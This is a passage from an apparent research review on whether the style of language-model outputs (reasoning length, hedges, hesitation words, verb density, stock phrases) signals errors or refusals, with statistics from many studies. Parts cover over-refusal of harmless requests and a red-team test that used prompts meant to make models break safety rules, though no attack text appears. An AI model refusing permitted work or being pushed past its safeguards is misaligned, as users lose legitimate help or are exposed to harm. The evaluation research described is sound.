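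DeepSeek-R1 was most accurate in the third and fourth groups, where its traces averaged 246 and 322 words. In the longest group, which averaged 4,525 words, its accuracy fell to 44.4%. The accuracy of R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, fell even further. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still 84.4% accurate in its longest group.

If a user flagged the longest fifth of DeepSeek-R1's traces for checking, 47% of the flagged traces would be wrong, compared with 14% of the others, and they would include 42 of the 91 errors. For Qwen3, the corresponding error rates would be 23% and 18%.

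For Qwen3, a short trace seems to be a good sign, although Zhai and colleagues conclude that length is essentially unrelated to accuracy for this model. Only 6% of the traces in its three shortest groups were wrong, compared with 24% of the rest. Very long traces weren't particularly likely to be wrong, but the groups are small, and the rise in accuracy between the last two amounts to seven more correct traces, which could be chance. With traces in the same group treated as ties, the table implies a pooled AUROC of about 0.69 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.70 for R1-Distill-7B, 0.63 for Qwen3 and 0.60 for QwQ.

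Zhai and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 and its imitator write unusually long traces when they struggle, while QwQ and Qwen3 routinely write long ones. They cut correct traces short after different numbers of steps and made the model answer immediately. For QwQ and Qwen3, the first step was enough for a correct answer in more than half of the correct traces, although those traces averaged 46 and 62 steps on MATH-500. If most of a trace is padding, its length is a weaker sign of how the attempt is going.

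The token limit may also explain part of the contrast between the two models. Zhai and colleagues report a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace. The 4,525 words in DeepSeek-R1's longest group would reach that limit at 1.8 tokens per word, which is plausible for text full of formulas, so many of those traces may have stopped before giving an answer. Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, which would exceed the limit even at one token per word, so the limit apparently didn't apply to its traces. Repeating the comparison without the unfinished traces would show how much of the contrast comes from the limit.

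### Whether training creates the signal

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ were both trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but very long traces are a much stronger sign of error for DeepSeek-R1. That suggests this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't by itself determine how well length predicts errors. R1-Distill-7B, which was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, shows the same pattern. Zhai and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that a reward for correctness alone gives a model no incentive to stop reasoning. This may explain why all four models write so much, but not why the longest traces fail so often for only two of them.

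Other evidence suggests that reasoning training does strengthen the signal. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that right and wrong responses differed only slightly in length for models without reasoning training, and more clearly for models with it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a similar result by Devic and colleagues, who measured how well trace length predicts correctness. They found an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and attributed the difference to reasoning training.

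Althoubi disputes this, because reasoning models differ from other models in many ways besides that training. Qwen3 allows a closer comparison, since the same model can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 and four other models, with eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems. A program checked the answers by exact match.

In open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness about equally well with reasoning mode on or off. The study's strongest link between length and correctness came from a model with no reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions, the results matched those of Devic and colleagues, and Althoubi concludes that the answer format matters, not the training. One plausible reason is that a model with reasoning mode off still writes out its steps for a mathematics problem but can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter.

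Qwen3 keeps its reasoning training when its reasoning mode is switched off, so that comparison tests the effect of writing a trace, not of having learned to write one. The result from the model without reasoning training is better evidence that length can predict errors without such training.

### Reasoning past a correct answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested the overthinking explanation directly. They stopped each trace after every step, made the model answer, and noted when it first got the answer right. They counted a trace as harmful overthinking if the model got the answer right at some step but wrong at the end.

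On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3 reached a correct answer and later abandoned it on 22.1% of the questions, which make up half of those it got wrong. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the rate was 33.3%, or four-fifths of its wrong answers. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9% and shortened its traces from 126 steps to 29 on average. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires already knowing the correct answer.

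Some of these early successes may be lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and a model that has to answer more than a hundred times will sometimes pick the right one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues reasonably reply that guessing should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. In their tests with images, it affected 11% of the multiple-choice questions that models solved at some point and 24% of the free-form ones.

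Stopping models sooner doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers stopped the models in the image tests once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9. But harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Early stopping may keep a model from correcting a mistake. Zhai and colleagues tried a cruder rule, which stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps contained the same final number. It removed 68% of the words and reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%.

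Overthinking therefore does cause errors, but length isn't a reliable sign of error because correct traces are also longer than they need to be. Across the models and benchmarks that Zhai and colleagues studied, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps in a correct trace were unnecessary.

### Idioms and social reasoning

The link is much weaker outside mathematics and science. *Stands to Reason* (Phelps, Wilkens et al., 2025) tested how well five models based on DeepSeek-R1 interpret idioms, for example judging whether "spill the beans" refers to a secret or to actual beans. It found no consistent relationship between trace length and correctness on four datasets. The strongest correlation was −0.305, for the largest model on one dataset, where length explained about 11% of the variation in correctness. On a dataset in English, Portuguese and Galician, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to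 0.13.

On two of the English datasets, the three larger models did all have weak negative correlations, between −0.12 and −0.18. Mistakes in the answer key may have hidden part of the link between length and error. When Phelps and colleagues reread a sample of these models' answers that had been marked wrong, they judged between a third and 60% of them to be valid.

The difficulty explanation predicts a weak link between length and error on idioms, because an obscure idiom calls for knowledge more than for extra steps. The results from Apple's small model, described earlier, also fit this explanation, since answer length predicted errors to some extent in school mathematics but hardly at all on trivia.

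Social reasoning appears to offer strong evidence that long reasoning causes errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories that require tracking what one character believes about another's beliefs, up to four levels deep. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and long wrong responses became more common with each added level. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%. When the researchers stopped the small model Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 48.1% in the main test.

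But Gong and colleagues also limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at roughly four characters per token, which is around where the limit would cut off a response. If the limit applied to o3, higher effort would also produce more unfinished answers. Qwen3-8B may have improved at 1,500 tokens because it had to answer before it ran out of space. These results may therefore reflect the output limit more than overthinking.

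### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Most of the evidence that longer traces fail more often in mathematics and chemistry comes from pooling different problems. Among programming agents, the early length signal disappeared when researchers compared runs on the same task, as described in the previous section. The link in mathematics and chemistry could also disappear if researchers compared traces on the same problem.

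MATH-500 assigns each problem one of five difficulty levels, so Zhai and colleagues' data can partly test whether difficulty explains the link between length and error. They kept only the DeepSeek-R1 traces that were no longer than the median for their level. These traces were 87.6% accurate, which implies about 72% for the longer half. Splitting the traces by length while ignoring level gives almost the same gap, 88% against 71%, so the official levels explain very little of the link. But problems at the same level still differ in difficulty, so this test controls for difficulty less well than comparing traces on the same problem would.

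The evidence for harmful overthinking is stronger, because Caldarella and colleagues compared different points in the same trace. The difficulty of the problem can't explain why a model gives a right answer at one point and a wrong one later. No one has tested whether someone could spot such a trace from its length alone.

Experiments that vary reasoning effort also keep the questions fixed, but their results conflict. More effort helped GPT-OSS in chemistry and hurt o3 on the belief stories. These experiments measure the effect of having a model reason more on every question, not whether the longer of two attempts at the same question is more likely to be wrong.

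Althoubi also tested seven voting methods that combine several answers to the same problem, giving more weight to answers with higher confidence scores. Across eight model setups and five benchmarks, none reliably beat a simple majority vote. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so even a signal with a high pooled AUROC may rarely change a decision.

When a user has only one answer to a mathematics problem, it is reasonable to check it if the trace is unusually long for that model. Choosing the shorter of two attempts at the same problem needs separate evidence that the shorter attempt is more likely to be correct. Zhai and colleagues collected three attempts at each problem and Althoubi collected eight, so either dataset could be used to test this without generating new model outputs.

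## Hedging, verbs and other word choices as signs of error

A reasoning model can express doubt in its final answer or in its reasoning trace. A hedge in the answer, such as "it was probably 1987", is for the reader. A hesitation word in the trace, such as "wait" or "alternatively", comes before the answer and may never be read. It could mark the point where the model drops one approach and tries another, which would make it part of the computation, or it could just be a habit of style. A model can also fill its trace with "wait" and then give its answer without a hedge, so evidence about one kind of word doesn't apply to the other.

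### Hedges in the final answer

Hedges affect whether people accept what an AI system says. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly those turns of a system's dialogue that were wrong. People accepted 34% of these turns, compared with 59% of the same kind of turn without hedges. Acceptance of correct turns barely changed. But this placement required knowing which turns were wrong. When the researchers used the system's own uncertainty to choose which turns to hedge, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct.

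The hedges that models write unprompted are less informative. In the study by Sadi and colleagues described earlier, these hedges predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. Models also often write no hedge at all. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested systems that answered partly from a model's own knowledge, and found no hedge word in 67% of answers from the system built on a Qwen model and 29% from the one built on a Llama model.

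A model can also hedge when its answer is correct. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered that looking into sunlight can bring on a sneeze, but added "I think" and "not completely confident". The model consistently gave the same answer on repeated attempts, so in this case agreement between attempts was a better sign of correctness than the hedging.

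### Hesitation words in right and wrong traces

The best evidence on traces comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*. They had reasoning models answer each question 100 times and counted words from short lists. The hedges included "perhaps", "might" and "could", and the "thinking markers" were "however", "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". They divided each count by the length of the response. For each question, they then subtracted the average for right responses from the average for wrong ones, and they averaged these differences over all questions.

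In two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 70 billion and 14 billion parameters, hedges and thinking markers were denser in wrong responses than in correct ones. Question difficulty can't explain the result because the analysis compared responses within the same task.

The same design bears on the question left open in the previous section, whether the longer of two attempts at one problem is more likely to be wrong. For reasoning models, the longer attempt was more likely to be wrong on average. Models without reasoning training showed little difference in length between right and wrong attempts, except for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of competition problems. In mathematics, the advantage of shorter responses was clearest on the hardest problems. Because these are averages, a few very long traces could account for part of the gap.

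Dividing word counts by trace length may not fully remove the effect of length. Suppose every trace starts with 200 words of setup that contain no hesitation words, followed by checking that contains three per 100 words. A 400-word trace would then have 1.5 per 100 words and a 1,000-word trace 2.4, even though the style of checking is identical. If wrong traces are longer, they would have a higher density of hesitation words for that reason alone. Comparing traces of similar length on the same question would show whether length explains the difference.

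It is also unclear how well these words predict failure. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the marker counts and report F1 scores of 0.75 for the larger model and 0.86 for the smaller one. The F1 score combines the share of responses labeled "correct" that really are correct with the share of correct responses that receive that label. A program that labeled every response "correct" would score 0.75 if 60% of the responses were correct and 0.86 if 76% were. The classifier also pooled different questions, so it could have learned to recognize the hard ones. The within-question gap is good evidence that a link exists, but the F1 scores are little help in judging its strength.

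Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, as evidence that hedges and similar words can indicate whether an answer is correct more reliably than trace length, and can transfer better to new material.

### Explanations of classroom talk

Models can also write a short explanation of an answer when asked. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, transcripts of mathematics lessons. The models labeled what the teacher was doing, such as restating a student's words or pressing a student for reasoning, and explained each label. The researchers compared the labels with those of trained educators.

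They then trained a classifier to predict from the words of an explanation whether the label was right. On 6,110 explanations held back for testing, it was 81.1% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.83. These and the other reported figures imply that about 54% of the labels were right, so always guessing "right" would have been only about 54% accurate.

Wrong labels came with more tentative words ("might", "could") and more words about thinking ("think", "realize"). Causal words such as "because" and "therefore" were more common with right labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 for wrong ones. The frequency of words such as "but" and "however" did not differ significantly, although "however" is on Wang and colleagues' list of thinking markers.

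The causal words are too rare to help judge whether a single label is right. At those rates, a 22-word explanation (the median length for correct labels of one teaching move) would contain a causal word about once in 25 cases when the label is right and once in 38 when it is wrong.

Most of the classifier's accuracy probably came from other words. For the label "restating", words such as "verbatim" and "repeats" predicted a correct label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" predicted a wrong one. If an explanation says the teacher rephrased a student, that is a reason to doubt that the teacher restated the student's words. The classifier had learned something about the content of the labels, which would not help on another task.

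Even hedges are ambiguous signs of error. In one explanation of a wrong label, the model describes a student's idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Ahtisham and colleagues present "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but the word is part of the student's idea. The sentence also contains "because", which is supposed to be a sign of a right label.

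The 81.1% may be too high for new lessons as well. The four models labeled many of the same utterances, and the researchers split the explanations into training and test data at random, so explanations of one utterance could end up in both. The classifier could then learn which utterances the models tend to get wrong. Classifiers trained for one label at a time had F1 scores ranging from 0.86 for "pressing for accuracy" down to 0.46 for getting students to relate to a classmate's idea. Errors by GPT-5 and o3 were easier to detect than errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

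### Hesitation after the answer has settled

If "wait" and "but" showed that a model was reconsidering, they should be more common while its answer could still change. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut each trace off after every sentence, made the model answer, and measured how probable its answer was. In most traces, a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, moved the model to its final answer.

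On average, the boundary was nearer the middle of the trace than the end. Google's Gemma 4 model often reached it within the first quarter, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark. The rest of the trace often included rechecking and expressions of doubt, but the answer stayed the same.

The researchers then counted the sentences that had a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. They left out later words because "but" in the middle of a sentence often doesn't signal reconsideration. These openings were about equally common before and after the boundary, and no word shifted in the same direction in all three models. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in two of them. Readers will often be wrong if they take "wait" as a sign that the model's answer is still unsettled.

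A second experiment tested how much the later text matters by changing 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, and in 61% when they came before it and the trace stopped at the boundary. With half the numbers altered, these rates fell to 72% and 27%, so the later text can still change an answer if it contains enough errors.

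None of this contradicts the result from Wang and colleagues, who compared right traces with wrong ones. Scalena and colleagues compared earlier and later parts of the same trace, and they tracked whether the model had reached its own final answer, not whether that answer was correct. A wrong trace could contain more hesitation words than a right one in both parts. The experiment with altered numbers didn't change the hesitation words, so it doesn't show what removing them would do. Together, the two studies suggest that hesitation words can accompany errors without showing when, or whether, the model reconsidered.

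Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows more directly whether it reconsidered. On one mathematics benchmark, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when it had confidently held a different answer along the way, compared with 306 when it went straight to its final answer. But repeated attempts at a problem tended to pass through the same intermediate answers, so even this signal depends heavily on the problem.

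### A significant but tiny association

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested eight models on a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on self-control. At each of 20 steps, the model could take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as failure.

In 13,780 failed runs, the researchers looked at the reasoning just before the agent took the reward. They counted causal, conditional and contrastive words, such as "because", "if" and "but", and checked whether the text contained statements both for waiting and for eating. This contradiction appeared in 0.43% of texts in the quarter with the lowest density of these words, and in 1.89% of texts in the quarter with the highest.

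The rank correlation is 0.040, with a p-value below 0.001. Squaring it gives 0.0016, so the density of these words accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in ranks. The correlation is statistically significant because there are so many runs, but it is too weak to be useful for judging any single run. The analysis also cannot show whether such words predict failure, because every run in it had failed.

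The researchers' method of detecting contradictions could have produced some of the link. For instance, the invented sentence "It would be better to wait, but I'll eat now" makes sense, yet it meets their definition of a contradiction. It also contains "would" and "but", which are on their conditional and contrastive word lists, respectively.

The same study shows how a comparison between models can mislead. In their reasoning before a failure, three of the more reliable models used about 2.0 to 2.4 words such as "might" and "perhaps" per 100 words, while two models that tended to give in early used 0.1 and 0.8. More hedging went with greater reliability across these models, but with error in the studies of traces and explanations. Although one of the reliable models, GPT-4o-mini, contributed only 15 failed runs, the contrast is a reason to judge a hedge against the habits of the model that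 wrote it. Training can also change those habits, as a later section describes.

### An early classifier with 220 features

Researchers studied grammatical features as signs of error before reasoning models existed. In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and measured 220 features of the short answers given by four versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The features included the number of adjectives, the variety of the vocabulary and the number of verbs per word. A classifier used them to predict whether an answer was truthful.

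The classifier was 75.6% accurate for the largest version, which sounds impressive until one considers how often that version was wrong. It answered 642 of 836 questions untruthfully, so a program that always guessed "untruthful" would have been right 76.8% of the time. The other versions give a similar picture:

| GPT-3 version | Classifier accuracy | Share of untruthful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest) | 69.1% | 69.1% |
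| Babbage | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| Curie | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Davinci (largest) | 75.6% | 76.8% |

The classifier beat the constant guess only for Curie, by about two percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier on TruthfulQA and tested it on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 26.1% in one direction and 23.5% in the other, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Each classifier probably gave most answers the label that was more common in its training data. Most TruthfulQA answers were untruthful, so labeling them all truthful would have been right only 23.2% of the time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier often favored one label and that their datasets were small.

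They report better results when transferring a classifier between versions of GPT-3, where accuracy usually dropped by less than five percentage points. But all four versions were usually untruthful on this test, so a classifier that had learned little more than to guess "untruthful" would transfer just as well.

### Which kinds of words are false

A different approach is to find the false words in a text and see what kinds of words they are. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, did this for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They built a dataset called HalluEntity by splitting the text into short units, such as "March 9, 1941", and labeling each one as hallucinated or not. These are the rates for individual words:

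| Word class | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns (names) | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Adpositions (such as "in" and "of") | 11.7% |

Part of this pattern comes from the labeling rules. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date was right but the place was wrong, so the researchers labeled "Ramos Mejia" as hallucinated. They treated neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, so a preposition could hardly count as false unless it was part of a longer false phrase.

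Hallucinations were also more common near the end of a sentence, where 36% of the last six words were hallucinated, compared with 9% of the first six. A sentence in a biography often starts with the person's name, which the user supplied, and ends with details that the model had to provide.

These rates help a reader decide which words to check. They don't show that a text with more nouns is more likely to contain an error than another text of the same length. A biography full of dates and places has many nouns whether those details are correct or false.

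Word classes can also help a program find false details. Yeh and colleagues compared methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to its words. With Llama 3 8B, the simplest method had an AUROC of 0.57. The best, which among other things keeps only informative words such as nouns and names, had 0.78. But even at its best setting, 62% of the units it flagged as false were actually correct, and it often flagged names simply because they were names.

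### Lexical density in collaborative games

Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, tested whether denser language is associated with success at a shared task. Two copies of a model each received private information, such as different photographs or chess positions, and had to solve a problem by exchanging short messages. Each player had only 128 tokens, so packing more information into each message should have helped.

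Lexical density did not correlate with success rates, and stronger models did not consistently have higher density. People playing a similar picture game scored about 25 for density, compared with 40 to 70 for the models, but succeeded more often, in 86–91% of games. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud, had no word limit and played under different rules.

The null result is evidence against the study's combined score as a sign of success, but it is weaker evidence about lexical density as linguists usually define it. The researchers multiplied the share of content words by a measure of how much new vocabulary each message introduced. The second factor lowers the score of players who keep discussing the same relevant detail, and can raise the score of players who stop too early, a common cause of failure in the picture games. The researchers' list of words without content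 even includes ordinary verbs such as "move" and "show".

### Verb density and accuracy

Direct tests of verb density against errors are very rare. Lee and colleagues report the clearest one in a single line of their results. On the science questions, GPT-3 answers with more verbs per word were slightly more likely to be truthful, with a correlation of 0.153, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, verb density was not among the ten features most strongly correlated with truthful answers, although a correlation of 0.093 was enough to make the list.

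Even the 0.153 could be due to chance. With about 500 answers, a correlation that large would arise by chance roughly six times in 10,000 in a test of a single feature. Lee and colleagues tested 220, which makes at least one such result much more likely. Answer length could also explain the correlation. In the same list of features, truthful answers repeated fewer words and contained fewer numbers, names and punctuation marks in total, as shorter answers generally would.

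Low verb density could plausibly be linked to errors, because a model that invents details adds dates, places and names, and each of these lowers the share of verbs. These kinds of words were also the most often false in HalluEntity. But if that is the mechanism, counting dates and names would measure it better than counting verbs. Verb density would also miss some errors. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) describes a type of error that often involves a verb and states the opposite of the truth. For example, replacing "bought" with "sold" can make a sentence false without changing its verb density.

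The format of an answer can change verb density a great deal. "The bridge opened in 1932 and spans 503 meters" has two verbs in nine words, a density of 0.22. "Year: 1932. Span: 503 meters" gives the same facts with no verbs. Changing 1932 to 1923 makes either version false without changing its density. "I don't know" has a density of 0.67 if helper verbs count, and TruthfulQA scores it as truthful. A model that gives this answer more often would therefore have a higher verb density and a better score.

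The type of question also affects verb density. Answers to "who" or "when" questions tend to consist of names and numbers, while answers to "how" or "why" questions need verbs. If a model is worse at dates than at explanations, that alone will make verb density correlate with accuracy.

Genre and audience also affect the use of word classes. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) asked a small Mistral model to write on the same topics for a five-year-old and in the style of someone with a PhD. Verb diversity, or how varied the verbs are, was 0.76 in the text for a five-year-old and 0.95 in the PhD-style text. Verb diversity isn't the same as verb density, but the difference shows how much a change of register can alter a measure based on verbs.

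The size of the difference between human and model writing can depend on which words are counted. *ChatGPT as speechwriter for the French presidents* (2024) found 154.1 verbs per 1,000 words in real presidential speeches and 151.9 in ChatGPT's imitations. When the count included word classes that go with verbs, such as pronouns and adverbs, the gap widened, with 338.6 in the real speeches and 289.9 in the imitations. The direction of the difference can also vary between models. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023), human journalists used more nouns and adjectives than the models did, whereas GPT-4o, as noted earlier, uses nominalizations far more often than people do.

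A useful test of verb density would compare right and wrong answers to the same question, in the same format and from the same model, as Wang and colleagues did for hesitation words. Until someone runs such a test, a low share of verbs is not a good reason to distrust an answer. The section on deception covers the separate question of whether verbs help to identify deliberate lies.

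## Length and stock phrases as signs of refusal

Refusals are easier to recognize by style than errors are. A wrong date looks just like a right one, so a reader has to know the correct date to spot the error. A refusal has to include a statement that the model won't do the task, usually in familiar words, because developers train models on similar sample refusals.

### Where stock refusals come from

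The refusals in training data can be very uniform. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) used 20 fixed templates, such as "I can't assist with that" and "I must decline that request", for all the responses to harmful requests in its safety-training data. It used more than one so that the model wouldn't learn a single pattern.

Some models do tend to repeat one stock phrase. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the taxonomy of refusals described earlier, GPT-4o refused 144 times without giving a reason, and 72% of those refusals were identical. The usual wording was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

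Training can even link refusal to a phrase that has nothing to do with safety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on responses that gave only a rationale, then repeated the training with "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every response. The models trained with this opening refused more harmless requests.

Stock phrases also change from one model version to the next. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 0–4%. A program that searched for "I'm sorry" would find most of GPT-4o's refusals but very few of GPT-5.3's.

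Some refusals contain no text from the model because a filter blocks the response. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 openly harmful biology prompts, and every refusal from an Anthropic model was such a block. Their phrase-matching program counts empty and blocked responses as refusals, whereas a simple phrase search would miss them.

### Three ways to label a refusal

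Researchers usually count refusals with a phrase list, a trained classifier or a language model used as a judge. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe all three in *Measuring What Matters*, a guide to testing chatbots based on their work at Singapore's government technology agency.

The easiest way to detect refusals is to search for stock phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a widely used list of 31 phrases, including "I cannot" and "As an AI", on 200 responses from 32 models. Human annotators counted 94 refusals. The reported accuracy figures imply that the list flagged 57 responses, 53 of them correctly. It missed the other 41 refusals, mostly because they used indirect language, so the absence of a stock phrase was poor evidence that the model had complied. Relying on the list would have given a refusal rate of 28.5%, when the true rate was 47%.

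Phrase lists can be much more accurate when they suit the models and prompts. The list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed with human labels 77.5% of the time, while phrase matching in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time. Weidener and colleagues compared their program with a panel of three model judges on 150 responses and found 97.3% agreement. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program missed.

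The same model's refusals can also be easier or harder to detect by stock phrases depending on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At one of the several temperatures tested in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 72.5% of responses began with a known refusal phrase, and another 6.5% were refusals that only a panel of judges could identify. At another temperature, these shares were 47.3% and 18.5%.

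A trained classifier learns from labeled examples, so it can recognize refusals whose wording isn't on any list. The classifier WildGuard agreed with the human labels 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching on the same responses. The remaining disagreements mostly involved responses that partly complied. Goh and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on general data may also miss refusals specific to a particular application.

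A language model used as a judge can follow written instructions and consider context. Goh and colleagues found this method the most effective for their two chatbots, though it takes more computation. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a model judge sorted responses into help, deflection and hard refusal. Its agreement with two human reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

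But style can mislead a judge. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a judge to detect abstentions, in which a model declines to answer, among 100 responses. The judge flagged 43, but most human annotators agreed on only 33. Most of the false alarms arose because the judge gave too much weight to hedging, even when the response ended with a definite answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges that rate safety can be similarly misled by apologies. The effect of tone alone may be small, however. In *Style Over Substance*, by Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), tone changed at most 2.1% of verdicts, and most judges barely reacted to style.

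*You Shouldn't Have Asked* tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge and got no usable label for five of 100 responses because the provider's filter intervened. Four of those five responses were refusals, so leaving out unlabeled responses could bias a refusal rate.

All three methods depend on how refusal is defined. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge rules for several difficult cases. A reply that begins "I must clarify" and offers nothing of substance counts as a refusal, and a request for a missing text counts as "ambiguous". Without such rules, two accurate labeling methods could produce different refusal rates for the same responses.

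### Refusals without hedges

*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, published in August 2026, gives the most detailed account of how current models word their refusals. The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting reasoning and standard modes separately, and collected 2,461 refusals. They classed 90% as explicit, meaning the model directly rejected the task with a phrase such as "I can't help with that". In the other 10%, the reader had to infer the refusal, for instance from "I don't feel comfortable" or from an answer other than the one requested.

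The study found no hedges, meaning phrases that weaken the refusal itself, such as "I may not be able to do it". But the human-checked sample contained none either, so the study couldn't test whether its judge, GPT-5.5, would have recognized them. Claude Opus 4.8 marked one hedge in that sample, but the human annotators disagreed. It is safer to conclude that hedged refusals of openly harmful requests are rare than that they never occur.

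The study also coded hedges only in full refusals, so its results exclude any hedges in the 3.75% of responses that partly fulfilled the user's request.

### Partial compliance

A model can hedge and still help with a request. Weidener and colleagues looked for this pattern in May 2026 using 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts asked for the same kind of work on targets with different levels of biological risk. The highest level was "dual-use", meaning research with both legitimate and harmful applications. Each model answered every prompt five times.

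Judges placed each response in one of five categories: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no usable response. Partial compliance meant addressing the task but leaving out something substantive, with explicit hedges or caveats. These are the results for four of the models on the dual-use prompts, with direct and indirect refusals combined:

| Model | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Refusal |
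|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 64.3% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.2% | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 96.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

DeepSeek R1 gave a hedged, incomplete answer more than a third of the time, while Amazon Nova Pro almost always complied in full. A yes-or-no count of refusals would make the two models look almost identical.

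Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least 10%. Weidener and colleagues describe these models as hedging but helping. The 10% cutoff groups very different models together. DeepSeek V3.2 barely meets it and usually complied without leaving anything out.

A hedge in these answers also doesn't necessarily show concern about misuse. Among the nine models' 540 partially compliant responses to dual-use prompts, judges linked only 32.4% to safety policy, dual-use risk or biosecurity. Across all the models, partial compliance and indirect refusal together were more common on the harmless prompts (18.0%) than on the dual-use ones (13.5%), which models more often refused outright. Hedging alone therefore doesn't show that a request was dangerous or that the model left out the dangerous part.

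Even people have trouble labeling partial responses. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. Studies also define partial refusal differently. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) uses the term for a response that completes the task but adds unnecessary moral advice. It counts such responses as refusals, which gives a higher refusal rate than counting only responses that decline the task.

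### The length of refusals and compliant answers

A one-line refusal is much shorter than a full answer, so length might help tell them apart. Failure-First, a research project on AI safety failures, tested this in 2026 on 832 responses from 12 models to prompts designed to make them break their safety rules. A language model labeled 370 responses as compliant and 462 as refusals.

With all the models pooled, the median compliant response had 858 tokens and the median refusal 434, a ratio of 1.98. The reported test statistic implies an AUROC of about 0.68 for length as a sign of compliance. But the ratio varied widely between models:

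| Model | Compliant responses | Refusals | Ratio of median lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 24B | 11 | 19 | 0.52 |
| LFM 1.2B | 32 | 29 | 0.86 |
| Llama 70B (free service) | 46 | 27 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33 | 54 | 1.15 |
| Nemotron 9B | 39 | 36 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40 | 54 | 2.27 |
| Llama 70B | 54 | 81 | 3.27 |
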